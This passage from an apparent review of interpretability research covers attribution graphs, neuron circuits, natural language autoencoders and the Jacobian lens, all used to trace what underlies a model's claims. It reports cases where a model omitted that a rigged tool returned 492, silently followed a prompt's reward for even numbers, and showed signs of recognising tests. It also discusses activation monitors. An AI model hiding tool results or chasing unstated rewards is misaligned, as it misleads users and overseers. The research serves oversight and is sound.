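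In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that makes the model name a capital, and this group and the Texas features together promoted "Austin". The graph also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues first labeled and grouped the features, then suppressed one group at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "name a capital" group, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the "name a capital" group, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

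They then identified the features for California, using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Substituting other places also worked, but they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly when the place wasn't a US state.

Like other steering results, the substitution would be weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing together with the suppression experiments, which changed features that were already active. Both results are also consistent with the model identifying a state and then looking up its capital.

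Even here, the intermediate node stands for a concept, Texas, rather than a proposition. One of the node's features is mainly active on text about the state's law and government. The facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas appear as links. This is closer to Davies's tacit knowledge than to a sentence stored in the model. A researcher looking for the basis of the claim has to infer the propositions from the links, which is fairly safe here because the prompt leaves little doubt about how the concepts are related.

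A graph can also show that a cause lies well before the claim. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", the graph traced the word back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Lindsey and colleagues could change the last word by steering toward a different rhyme, but only when they steered at the end of the first line. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

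In another case, the model worked backward from a target answer to choose an intermediate value that would lead to it, although its written reasoning looked like a forward calculation. If the museum assistant did the same after a leading question, it might cite a closure notice because it had already chosen the answer "closed". A researcher could in principle use the graph to distinguish this from an answer based on the notice.

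### The tool that returned 492

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company used attribution graphs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored tool results that were wrong or surprising. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such conversation in detail.

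A user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to find the answer with a code execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. In the system prompt, which they have not published in full, they told the model that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons and that it should report results accurately. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned 492.

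The researchers first used an activation verbalizer. Its descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and then looked back at this answer instead of the tool's. The descriptions mentioned deception and awareness that something was incorrect only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone.

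They then computed an attribution graph from sparse autoencoder features. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, before the model called the tool. When the model wrote its answer, it attended more strongly to its earlier result than to the tool's output, so a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

Ameisen and colleagues also found features for final digits when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the graph computed the last digit, while others estimated the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 changed only the last digit of the model's answer, from 95 to 98.

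We know without internal evidence that the model didn't copy 491 from the tool, but the evidence helps us tell when it arrived at that answer. The verbalizer and the graph both suggest that the model had the answer while it was reading the problem, rather than getting it by redoing the calculation after seeing and doubting 492. This is more credible because two different methods agree, although both interpret the same model's activations.

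How the model's answer relates to its beliefs depends on what the model was claiming. The number 491 is the correct answer to the problem and matches the model's own calculation. But giving that number could also imply that the tool had returned 491, which is false, and the model's activations contained information about the tool's true output.

The graph is still a hypothesis about the cause. The obvious test is to suppress the "ends in 91" features at the problem's tokens and see whether the model then reports 492, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report doing this here. The features also represent only final digits, not the proposition that the answer is 491, let alone that the tool is unreliable.

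The result also doesn't explain why the model attended more to its own answer. The model may have detected a mistake in the tool's output, in which case it would only need to tell the user. Or it may favor whatever answer it reaches first, which would need a different correction because it might do so even when the tool is right.

### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successful cases, which they call a biased sample, and even these graphs cover only a small part of the model's computation. They warn that in a safety audit there would be "a very significant likelihood" of missing the important computation.

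One reason is that error terms can contribute to a feature but have no incoming links and no interpretation, so the influence can't be traced back any further. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost every node at the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognized the request. In their section of a joint review, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that other groups have reproduced many of the original findings on open models, but that error terms often block the important paths there too.

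Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also doesn't show why the model attended where it did. In one example, a user asks when World War II ended and offers three dates, and the model correctly chooses "(B)", which is 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature active just after the letter B in the question, but not to the model's knowledge that 1945 was right, because that knowledge affected where the model directed its attention. Further work found three features, not revealed by the graph, that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that they mattered.

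The museum claim could easily have the same problem. Suppose the web page contains a timetable, and the model copies "closed" from the row for Monday. The graph would link the word to the timetable but not show why the model used that row. The proposition that today is Monday would be part of the claim's basis but could be missing from the graph.

The attribution also leaves out features that stayed inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case where the model made up a paper by a researcher, apparently because the researcher's familiar name suppressed the "can't answer" features. Explaining that claim requires finding out why those features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, which requires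 some idea of what to look for.

The labels and groups depend on human judgment. Twelve prompts led Claude 3.5 Haiku to write "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve, so one step in a diagram may be several narrower features that someone decided to combine. Even in arithmetic, where researchers can test a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, Ameisen and colleagues initially mislabeled some features. They thought one represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually adds numbers ending in 6 and 9. None of the automatic grouping methods they tried covered all the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a method that reduces the manual work, but it may not make the groups more accurate.

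### Whether the replacement works like the original

A graph describes the replacement model, so its usefulness depends on how closely that model's mechanisms match those of the original model. For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured the effects on later features in the original model. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence predicted by the graphs was 0.72. This is high enough to select features for further tests, but too low to rely on any single link.

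They also made the same changes to activations in both models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Long chains of reasoning are therefore less certain than short ones.

Successful interventions don't fully solve the problem. Ameisen and colleagues held part of the computation at preset values, so a test of a direct link was almost certain to succeed. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, the real test is whether suppressing A affects C and the output. To change what the model wrote, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activity rather than just remove them by setting them to zero. They also typically intervened on the range of layers that gave the largest effect. A claim that changes under these conditions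 depends on the features to some extent, but the size of the change is a poor measure of how much.

Another weakness of cross-layer transcoders is that they can hide steps the model really takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. In the cross-layer version, features in the first layer replaced the whole path, which makes the graph easier to read. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical network whose workings are known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step links that gave the same outputs. The penalty for using many features can favor this replacement.

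That result affects how we interpret the direct links from Dallas to Austin in the Dallas graph. They might be a shortcut that Claude 3.5 Haiku had memorized or a product of the transcoder. We could find out by holding the Texas features at their original activity while suppressing the Dallas features. If "Austin" became less likely, the model would have some route that bypassed Texas.

A transcoder can match every layer's output and still use a different mechanism from the model's. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread illustrates this with absolute values. A layer can compute the absolute value of x with two neurons, one active for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. But if one number appears very often in the training data, a transcoder could reduce its loss by adding a feature that recognizes that number and supplies the answer. Its output would be right, but the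 graph would show a memorized answer where the model had done a calculation.

### Circuits made of neurons

Some of these problems come from the transcoder, so it would help to do without one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is possible for some tasks. Its method uses the model's own neurons as nodes, so it needs no trained dictionary and has no error terms.

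Researchers had mostly avoided neurons because a *circuit*, a part of the network responsible for some behavior, seemed to need too many of them. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the output of the feed-forward layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring each neuron before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

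Their main test was grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads, for example, "The parents" or "The parent", and m is its score for "are" minus its score for "is". If a neuron has the value v for the first text and v′ for the second, its importance is

(v − v′) × ∂m/∂v.

The derivative ∂m/∂v measures how strongly a small change in the neuron affects m. Arora and colleagues compute it in a linear approximation of the model, with attention frozen as in an attribution graph. They average the result over many pairs of sentences and keep the neurons with the highest scores.

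Arora and colleagues then test the circuit in the original model by setting neurons to their average values. *Faithfulness* measures how much of the behavior remains when only the circuit is left intact, and *completeness* measures how much remains when only the circuit is removed. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Suppose m is normally 5, and 1 when every neuron is at its average. If m is 4.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If m is 1.4 with the circuit removed, completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. With about 200 neurons, they came close to a perfect score on both.

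They also repeated the experiment on cities, states and capitals with Llama 3.1 8B. Small sets of neurons represented separate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. This makes it less likely that the Texas step was an artifact of Anthropic's transcoder, although a result from another model can't confirm what Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

Using neurons leaves the other limits in place. The method still takes attention as given, so it could miss why the model chose the Monday row, as a transcoder graph could. People still have to interpret the neurons, and each neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The grammar scores are also averages over sentences built from a few templates, and a circuit that works well on average may not explain a particular answer.

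### Several circuits for one behavior

A deeper problem is that more than one circuit may pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check nearly every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. When they ran each part of the network with everything else removed, 85 circuits reproduced the network's behavior perfectly.

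They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical operations. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same result through different intermediate steps. The 85 circuits had a total of 45,543 interpretations that fitted their activations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two ways of computing XOR and searching for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps, including under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method, so this didn't narrow the explanations to one either. Substitutions like the one from Texas to California test the same kind of agreement, so passing them doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one that fits.

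The number of explanations mostly grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because less of the network was idle, but the decline stopped at about four functions. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

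Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should explain why. They also consider whether uniqueness matters, since someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that works.

Finding the basis of a claim is more demanding. If one circuit runs from the calendar to "closed" and another from the web page to "closed", the criterion for the 85 circuits can't determine which one was responsible. It tests only whether a circuit would be sufficient with everything else removed, and nothing was removed in the actual run.

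An attribution graph avoids part of this problem because it starts from everything that was active and assigns each link a value. The full graph is unique for a given replacement model, but researchers can choose different replacement models, as the Copenhagen example showed, and none of the usual checks identifies one as correct. If graphs made with two kinds of transcoder and with neurons all traced "closed" to Monday, the match would be much more credible than if only one graph did.

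Circuits can also change with the data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that a component's measured causal effect varies greatly between inputs, and that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes part of this variation to the models themselves, because differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the examples used to find it change slightly.

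Such instability is a serious defect in a circuit that is supposed to explain a whole task, but for a single claim it may reflect a real difference. The model could give the same answer to "Is the museum open today?" and "The museum's closed today, isn't it?" for different reasons, in which case a method that gave both the same graph would be wrong. A useful check is to make a change that shouldn't matter, such as adding an extra space or substituting a synonym in an unrelated sentence. If the main path then moves from the calendar to the web page, either the model's reasons are very fragile or the graph is unreliable, and only intervening on both paths can show which.

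## Translating activations into sentences

An attribution graph links concepts, but a researcher still has to work out which propositions the links stand for. A sentence can state a proposition directly, including who did what and whether something is denied. If a second language model could read the museum assistant's activations and write "the user expects to hear that the museum is closed", a researcher would have a possible basis for the claim without having to think of it first. It is difficult to check whether such a sentence accurately describes the activations.

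Activation verbalizers have already produced useful hypotheses. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the other language well before the reply began, as if the model took the user for a foreign speaker. They suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language, and they later found such examples. They find it hard to imagine what they could have asked a more targeted tool to get the same idea.

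### How a natural language autoencoder works

The tool they used is a *natural language autoencoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but in place of a list of active features it produces an English text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that the method takes three copies of one language model. The *target* is the model under study and stays unchanged. The *verbalizer* turns one of the target's activations into a description, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The procedure, published in May 2026, has four steps:

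1. Run the target on some text and save its activation h at one token and one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network. Scale h to length 1.
2. Give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h in place of the vector for one special token. The verbalizer writes a description z of four or five short passages.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which outputs an estimate of the activation, AR(z).
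4. Measure the squared distance ‖h − AR(z)‖². Its average over many activations is the loss, L.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring AR(z) closer to h. The verbalizer has no correct descriptions to copy, so it learns by reinforcement learning. It generates different descriptions, and training makes the ones that give the reconstructor a smaller error more likely.

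The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*, 1 − L/L₀, where L is the autoencoder's reconstruction loss and L₀ is the loss from always guessing the average activation. If L₀ is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This loss does not require the descriptions to be readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. They therefore gave both models a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read texts cut off at random points and described what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. During reinforcement learning, a penalty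 kept the verbalizer close to the writing style it had learned.

Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, described in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026). The method's descriptions often got the broad topic right but did not seem to be good accounts of what the model was thinking.

### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a verbalizer that answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they may take an activation from a conversation where the user told the assistant to invent a paradox about quantum mechanics, and ask the oracle how the assistant engages the user.

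For the museum claim, a direct question would be convenient, because a general description may not mention the user's expectations. But if a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user wants to hear "closed", the oracle may guess yes from the question alone because that sounds likely. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rephrased a question, their oracles' scores shifted by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. Their training recipe was minimal, so better oracles are probably possible. But known answers are available only for some kinds of question, and usually not for questions about the basis of an ordinary claim.

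### Editing a description to test dependence

A description is only a reading, but the reconstructor makes it possible to turn it into an intervention. A researcher changes some words in the description z to get an edited version z′, passes both through the reconstructor, and takes the difference:

Δ = AR(z′) − AR(z).

The researcher then adds this direction to the original activation while the target runs,

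h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this with Opus 4.6 on the "rabbit" couplet from the attribution experiments. At the end of the first line, the descriptions again pointed to a planned rhyme. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model switched to the new rhyme roughly half the time, with some odd endings such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the steering may simply have made that word more likely.

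Their second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions at the formula's last character mentioned that even numbers were rewarded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized", averaged the resulting direction over five descriptions, and added it at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random direction added, and it still always answered with a number.

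The edit changed no numbers, so it's hard to explain the result as a push toward a particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured a belief that influenced the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state is causally connected to the choice but not that it must be a belief. The direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized, whether the original state was a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to answer in a certain way.

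This objection is less damaging than it looks for finding the basis of a claim, because a representation of the instructions could be the basis if it represents even numbers as being rewarded. The larger problem, as usual with steering, is that a strong enough push can change an answer that didn't depend on the original state. A random direction is also a weak control. In a similar test on a math problem that Gemma 3 27B had answered wrongly, editing the mistake out of the description made the model give the right answer, but a direction made in the same way from a different problem worked 17% of the time.

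The reward result is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt or the size of the reward changed how often Opus 4.6 chose even numbers, and the behavior did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. The result shows that a sentence about an activation can guide a successful intervention, but not how often such sentences would do so.

### Confabulation

Natural language autoencoders often *confabulate*, meaning their descriptions contain confident but false statements. For the couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

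Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to compare descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations with the texts it had been reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) cites their finding that 64% of statements about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% about a particular entity and 24% about a detail. The false statements were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a real collection of records that the passage didn't mention. So if a description of the museum assistant's activation mentioned a closure and a burst pipe, the closure would be more credible than the burst pipe.

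Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and found that statements which recurred were more likely to be true. They also deleted one statement at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true statements worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to check any single statement.

These tests cover only statements about the text, which can be checked by reading it. Statements such as "the model suspects a test" can't be checked this way, and a researcher looking for a basis needs these most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether such statements became more or less common when they should. Descriptions mentioned testing more often in safety and ability tests than in ordinary use, more often when the researchers steered the model toward awareness of being tested,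 and generally less often when they made the test prompts more realistic. Anthropic reports such descriptions for 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and for less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

Something in the activations evidently differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that it could be a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting, since that would respond to the same changes. A model can represent that a question looks like an exam without representing that someone is testing it.

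More training may not reduce false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that it rose as reconstruction improved in three smaller open models. They also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. More than 75% of the statements from each one were contradicted or unsupported by the text. This isn't quite an error rate, because a true statement about the model's own thinking could count as unsupported. The descriptions were still informative, since another model that saw only a description could pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

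One example shows that a description can be false but still informative. The text gave a singer's stage name, Jonn Hart, and real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description mentioned an "actual full name" but gave it as Kristopher Ellis. A reader would learn that the text reveals someone's real name, but would get the name wrong.

### Why a good reconstruction is not enough

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that reconstruction tests whether a description *identifies* an activation, not whether the description is correct. A guest at a party may ask about "the man drinking champagne" and be understood, even if the man's glass contains water. Likewise, the reconstructor can find the right activation from an incorrect description that contains enough clues.

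*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that warm-started an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately false summaries written by Claude. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of this autoencoder's statements were implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one warm-started on normal summaries. The normal autoencoder wasn't very truthful either, and its share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

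This may be because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the passage about that word matters most for reconstruction. Reinforcement learning did remove useless material. When every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, the verbalizer dropped that sentence within 100 training steps. So a falsehood can survive if it helps the reconstructor or is attached to something that does.

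Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual statements by replacing each with a false alternative, such as a different name, and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. In Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, the replacement made a detectable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific statements. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose facts were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. Most of that reliance disappeared with an independently trained reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in their own autoencoders, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little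 harm to the reconstructions.

A verbalizer may also supply facts that the target never used. Because it is a copy of the target, it may have learned that many museums close on Mondays. If it detects "museum" and "Monday" in an activation, it could write "the museum is closed on Mondays" even if the target got this museum's hours from a web page. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that verbalizers can pass common benchmarks without access to the target's activations. In tests on math problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up descriptions of activations from the problem statement alone. The best of ten could usually be used to reconstruct the activation as well as the real description could.

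Better rewards can reduce these problems. Lek and colleagues point out that the standard reward gives no credit for some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly narrows this to left or right. Those two directions average to zero, but so do all four, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer earns no extra reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the description now helps by ruling out "up". In three models, this preserved much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of unsupported statements. A more direct remedy is to reward names and numbers that occur in the text. In one test on a Qwen model, this raised the share that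 did from 12% to 42% without making reconstruction worse. But it can't reward true statements about the model's reasons, because those reasons aren't in the text.

### Influence and its effect

A description may correctly report what influenced a model and what it answered, but omit whether the first caused the second. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, the outcome, tested two released autoencoders on this point. Sood asked opinion questions twice, once neutrally and once with some influence, such as a user's stated preference for one option. An answer counted as swayed if it changed to the suggested option. A simple classifier then tried to recover three facts from the words in the descriptions of the influenced runs:

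| Fact to recover from the description | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Which option the influence favored | 0.814 and 0.922, where measurable |
| Which answer the model gave | At least 0.980 |
| Whether the influence changed the answer | 0.577 to 0.601 |

The descriptions barely contain the third fact, whether the influence worked, which a researcher needs for the leading question about the museum. A probe trained on the same activations did better by 0.06 to 0.28, so the verbalizer had left out some available information. Sood then added a sentence to the descriptions stating whether the influence had worked. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one, so training probably never rewarded the verbalizer for including this fact.

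The third score was much higher on another dataset, 0.829 to 0.920, but that dataset had only 32 distinct statements, and similar wording may have helped the classifier. Sood read only one token per run, so descriptions from other tokens might contain more. But an activation from one run may not encode whether the answer would have been different without the influence, since that is a fact about another run, so the neutral rerun remains the more direct test.

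### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. It produces lists of words and needs no second language model.

To build the lens for layer ℓ, researchers measure how a small change to the residual stream h at token t affects the final layer at that token and every later one. They average these effects over many tokens and 1,000 prompts:

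J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t.

The result is a single matrix for each layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h)).

Here norm rescales the vector, W converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words are those the activation tends to promote across many contexts. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to use a word from the role a concept plays in one prompt.

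The lists can contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done". In safety tests, they sometimes included "fake" and "fictional", although the model hadn't mentioned being tested. The directions also causally affect the output, as the Texas features do in the Dallas example. When a model completes "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", replacing the direction for France with one for another country can change the answer.

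For the museum assistant, the list might contain "closed", "Monday" and "website", but like a list of dictionary features, it wouldn't show how the concepts are related. The lens reads the same verbalizable workspace in which Dawlah and colleagues' probes could barely detect who did what to whom. It also covers only single-token concepts, so "burst pipe" could appear only as separate words, if at all.

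Anthropic asked an outside researcher to review the work publicly. The reviewer considered the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. They expected it to miss some concepts and give false positives for others. The reviewer's team reproduced several results on a Qwen model and noticed that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared after ambiguous sentences. English has no single token for that idea, so the lens might have missed it on a model with an English vocabulary.

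A small pilot study shows how easily the word lists can mislead. It used a DeepSeek model that follows political guidelines on topics such as Taiwan, and looked for words that were prominent in the lens but missing from the answer. For proper nouns, this signal separated 95 sensitive questions from matched harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.97. But questions about China that were unrelated to the guidelines produced 89% of the signal. When further training made the model state the approved positions more consistently, the signal rose to 130% of its earlier level, although the experimenters had expected less conflict in a model that believed its answers. They tested only one model and didn't check whether its beliefs had changed. The safest conclusion is that the lens detected the topic rather than a lie.

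### How easily a belief can be decoded

Researchers can also use text produced from activations to compare two answers they already have in mind. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues published such a measure in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (February 2026). They insert an activation from a model's reasoning in place of the "x" in a new prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the model continues the text. They repeat this at several layers. If one of the answers is "Paris", the activation scores 1 for Paris if the word appears in any continuation, and 0 otherwise.

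The *belief dominance* of an answer is its average score over the layers and tokens examined. If "Paris" can be decoded from 120 of 200 activations and "New York" from 70, their dominance is 0.60 and 0.35, a difference of 0.25 in favor of Paris.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how this difference changed when they added false information to factual questions. The table gives the median difference over 300 questions and shows the wording for one of them. Positive values favor the true answer.

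| Added to "What is the capital of France?" | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| New York is a city | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The capital of France is New York | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same, according to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, according to Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |

The false assertion had a much larger effect than a neutral mention of New York, so the measure responds to more than the presence of a word. A reliable source also had more effect than an unreliable one, as it should if the measure reflects belief. To test for causation, the researchers took an activation that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added it repeatedly during the reasoning. This shifted the scores for the two answers toward the unchosen one in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. In some cases, the model's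 answer changed too. Unrelated activations had no similar effect.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a concept representation that guides the model's response, which "is not necessarily what the model holds to be true". This is looser than an internal proposition that the model treats as true. If the model reasons at length about why the capital *isn't* New York, "New York" may be easy to decode throughout. Averaging over the whole text reduces the effect of brief mentions but not of a long rebuttal. The measure also changes with instructions. The difference was −0.49 when the prompt instructed Gemma to treat the user's input as authoritative, compared with −0.01 when it instructed the model to trust its own knowledge. The model may have changed its belief about the capital, or it may only have been preparing the answer it was told to give.

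For the museum assistant, a researcher could compare how dominant "open" and "closed" are with and without the leading question. A shift toward "closed" would show that the question affected the model's processing before it answered, but not that the question changed the model's belief.

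## Cost and coverage when every claim must be matched

Most of the experiments so far examined a few answers closely. A system for everyday use would have to match every claim while the model was still writing. To compare the methods, suppose the museum assistant responds to a 200-token question with a 400-token answer containing 15 claims. The assistant is the size of Gemma 2 9B, with 42 layers and a residual stream of 3,584 numbers. It has 9 billion weights, so it does roughly 9 billion multiplications per token. Figures below without a named source are estimates for this example.

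### Finding the claims

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) checks names and other entities instead of claims. A name has clear boundaries, so a detector can check it as it appears, but a claim has to be extracted after the sentence is complete. The paper's probes detected made-up entities in long answers from Llama 3.3 70B with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method based on the model's uncertainty.

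With 15 claims in 400 tokens, each claim takes up about 27 tokens on average. The model computes the activations that lead to a claim before the claim is complete, so the system must save them as the model writes. Saving every layer's activations for the whole answer takes about 120 megabytes. That is manageable for one conversation, but a server may handle hundreds at once.

### What each method costs

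A plain probe needs by far the least computation to run. At one layer it does 3,584 multiplications per token, less than a millionth of the model's own work. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that its probes used about a million times less computation than a language model used as the monitor. The main one-time requirement is labeled examples. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, trained a toxicity probe for GPT-2 on 1,400 comments in about four minutes on a laptop. A single truth probe could serve all 15 claims. If it needs contrast pairs, the model must also process two versions of a question for each claim, or about 600 extra tokens in total.

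Probes need more compute when they read more of the model. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 monitors at once alongside Gemma 2 9B. When the monitors read every layer and token, the model kept 95% to 96% of its normal speed with linear probes, but only 66% to 81% with small neural networks or probes on dictionary features. Many of these monitors had random weights, so the test measured speed, not accuracy.

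Concept dictionaries take much more computation to train than to use. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained one with 512,000 entries for OpenAI's GPT-4o on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. Encoding an activation with a smaller dictionary of about 16,000 entries takes 59 million multiplications, by Spanioli and David's figures. In their 42-layer model, this adds less than 1% to the model's total computation if done at one layer, and about 27% if done at every layer.

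The Jacobian lens needs no labels. Fitting it on 1,000 prompts for a model of this size would take between five hours and two days on an H100, a data-center GPU, depending on prompt length. Each reading then adds about 10% to the model's computation per layer, nearly all of it to score the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

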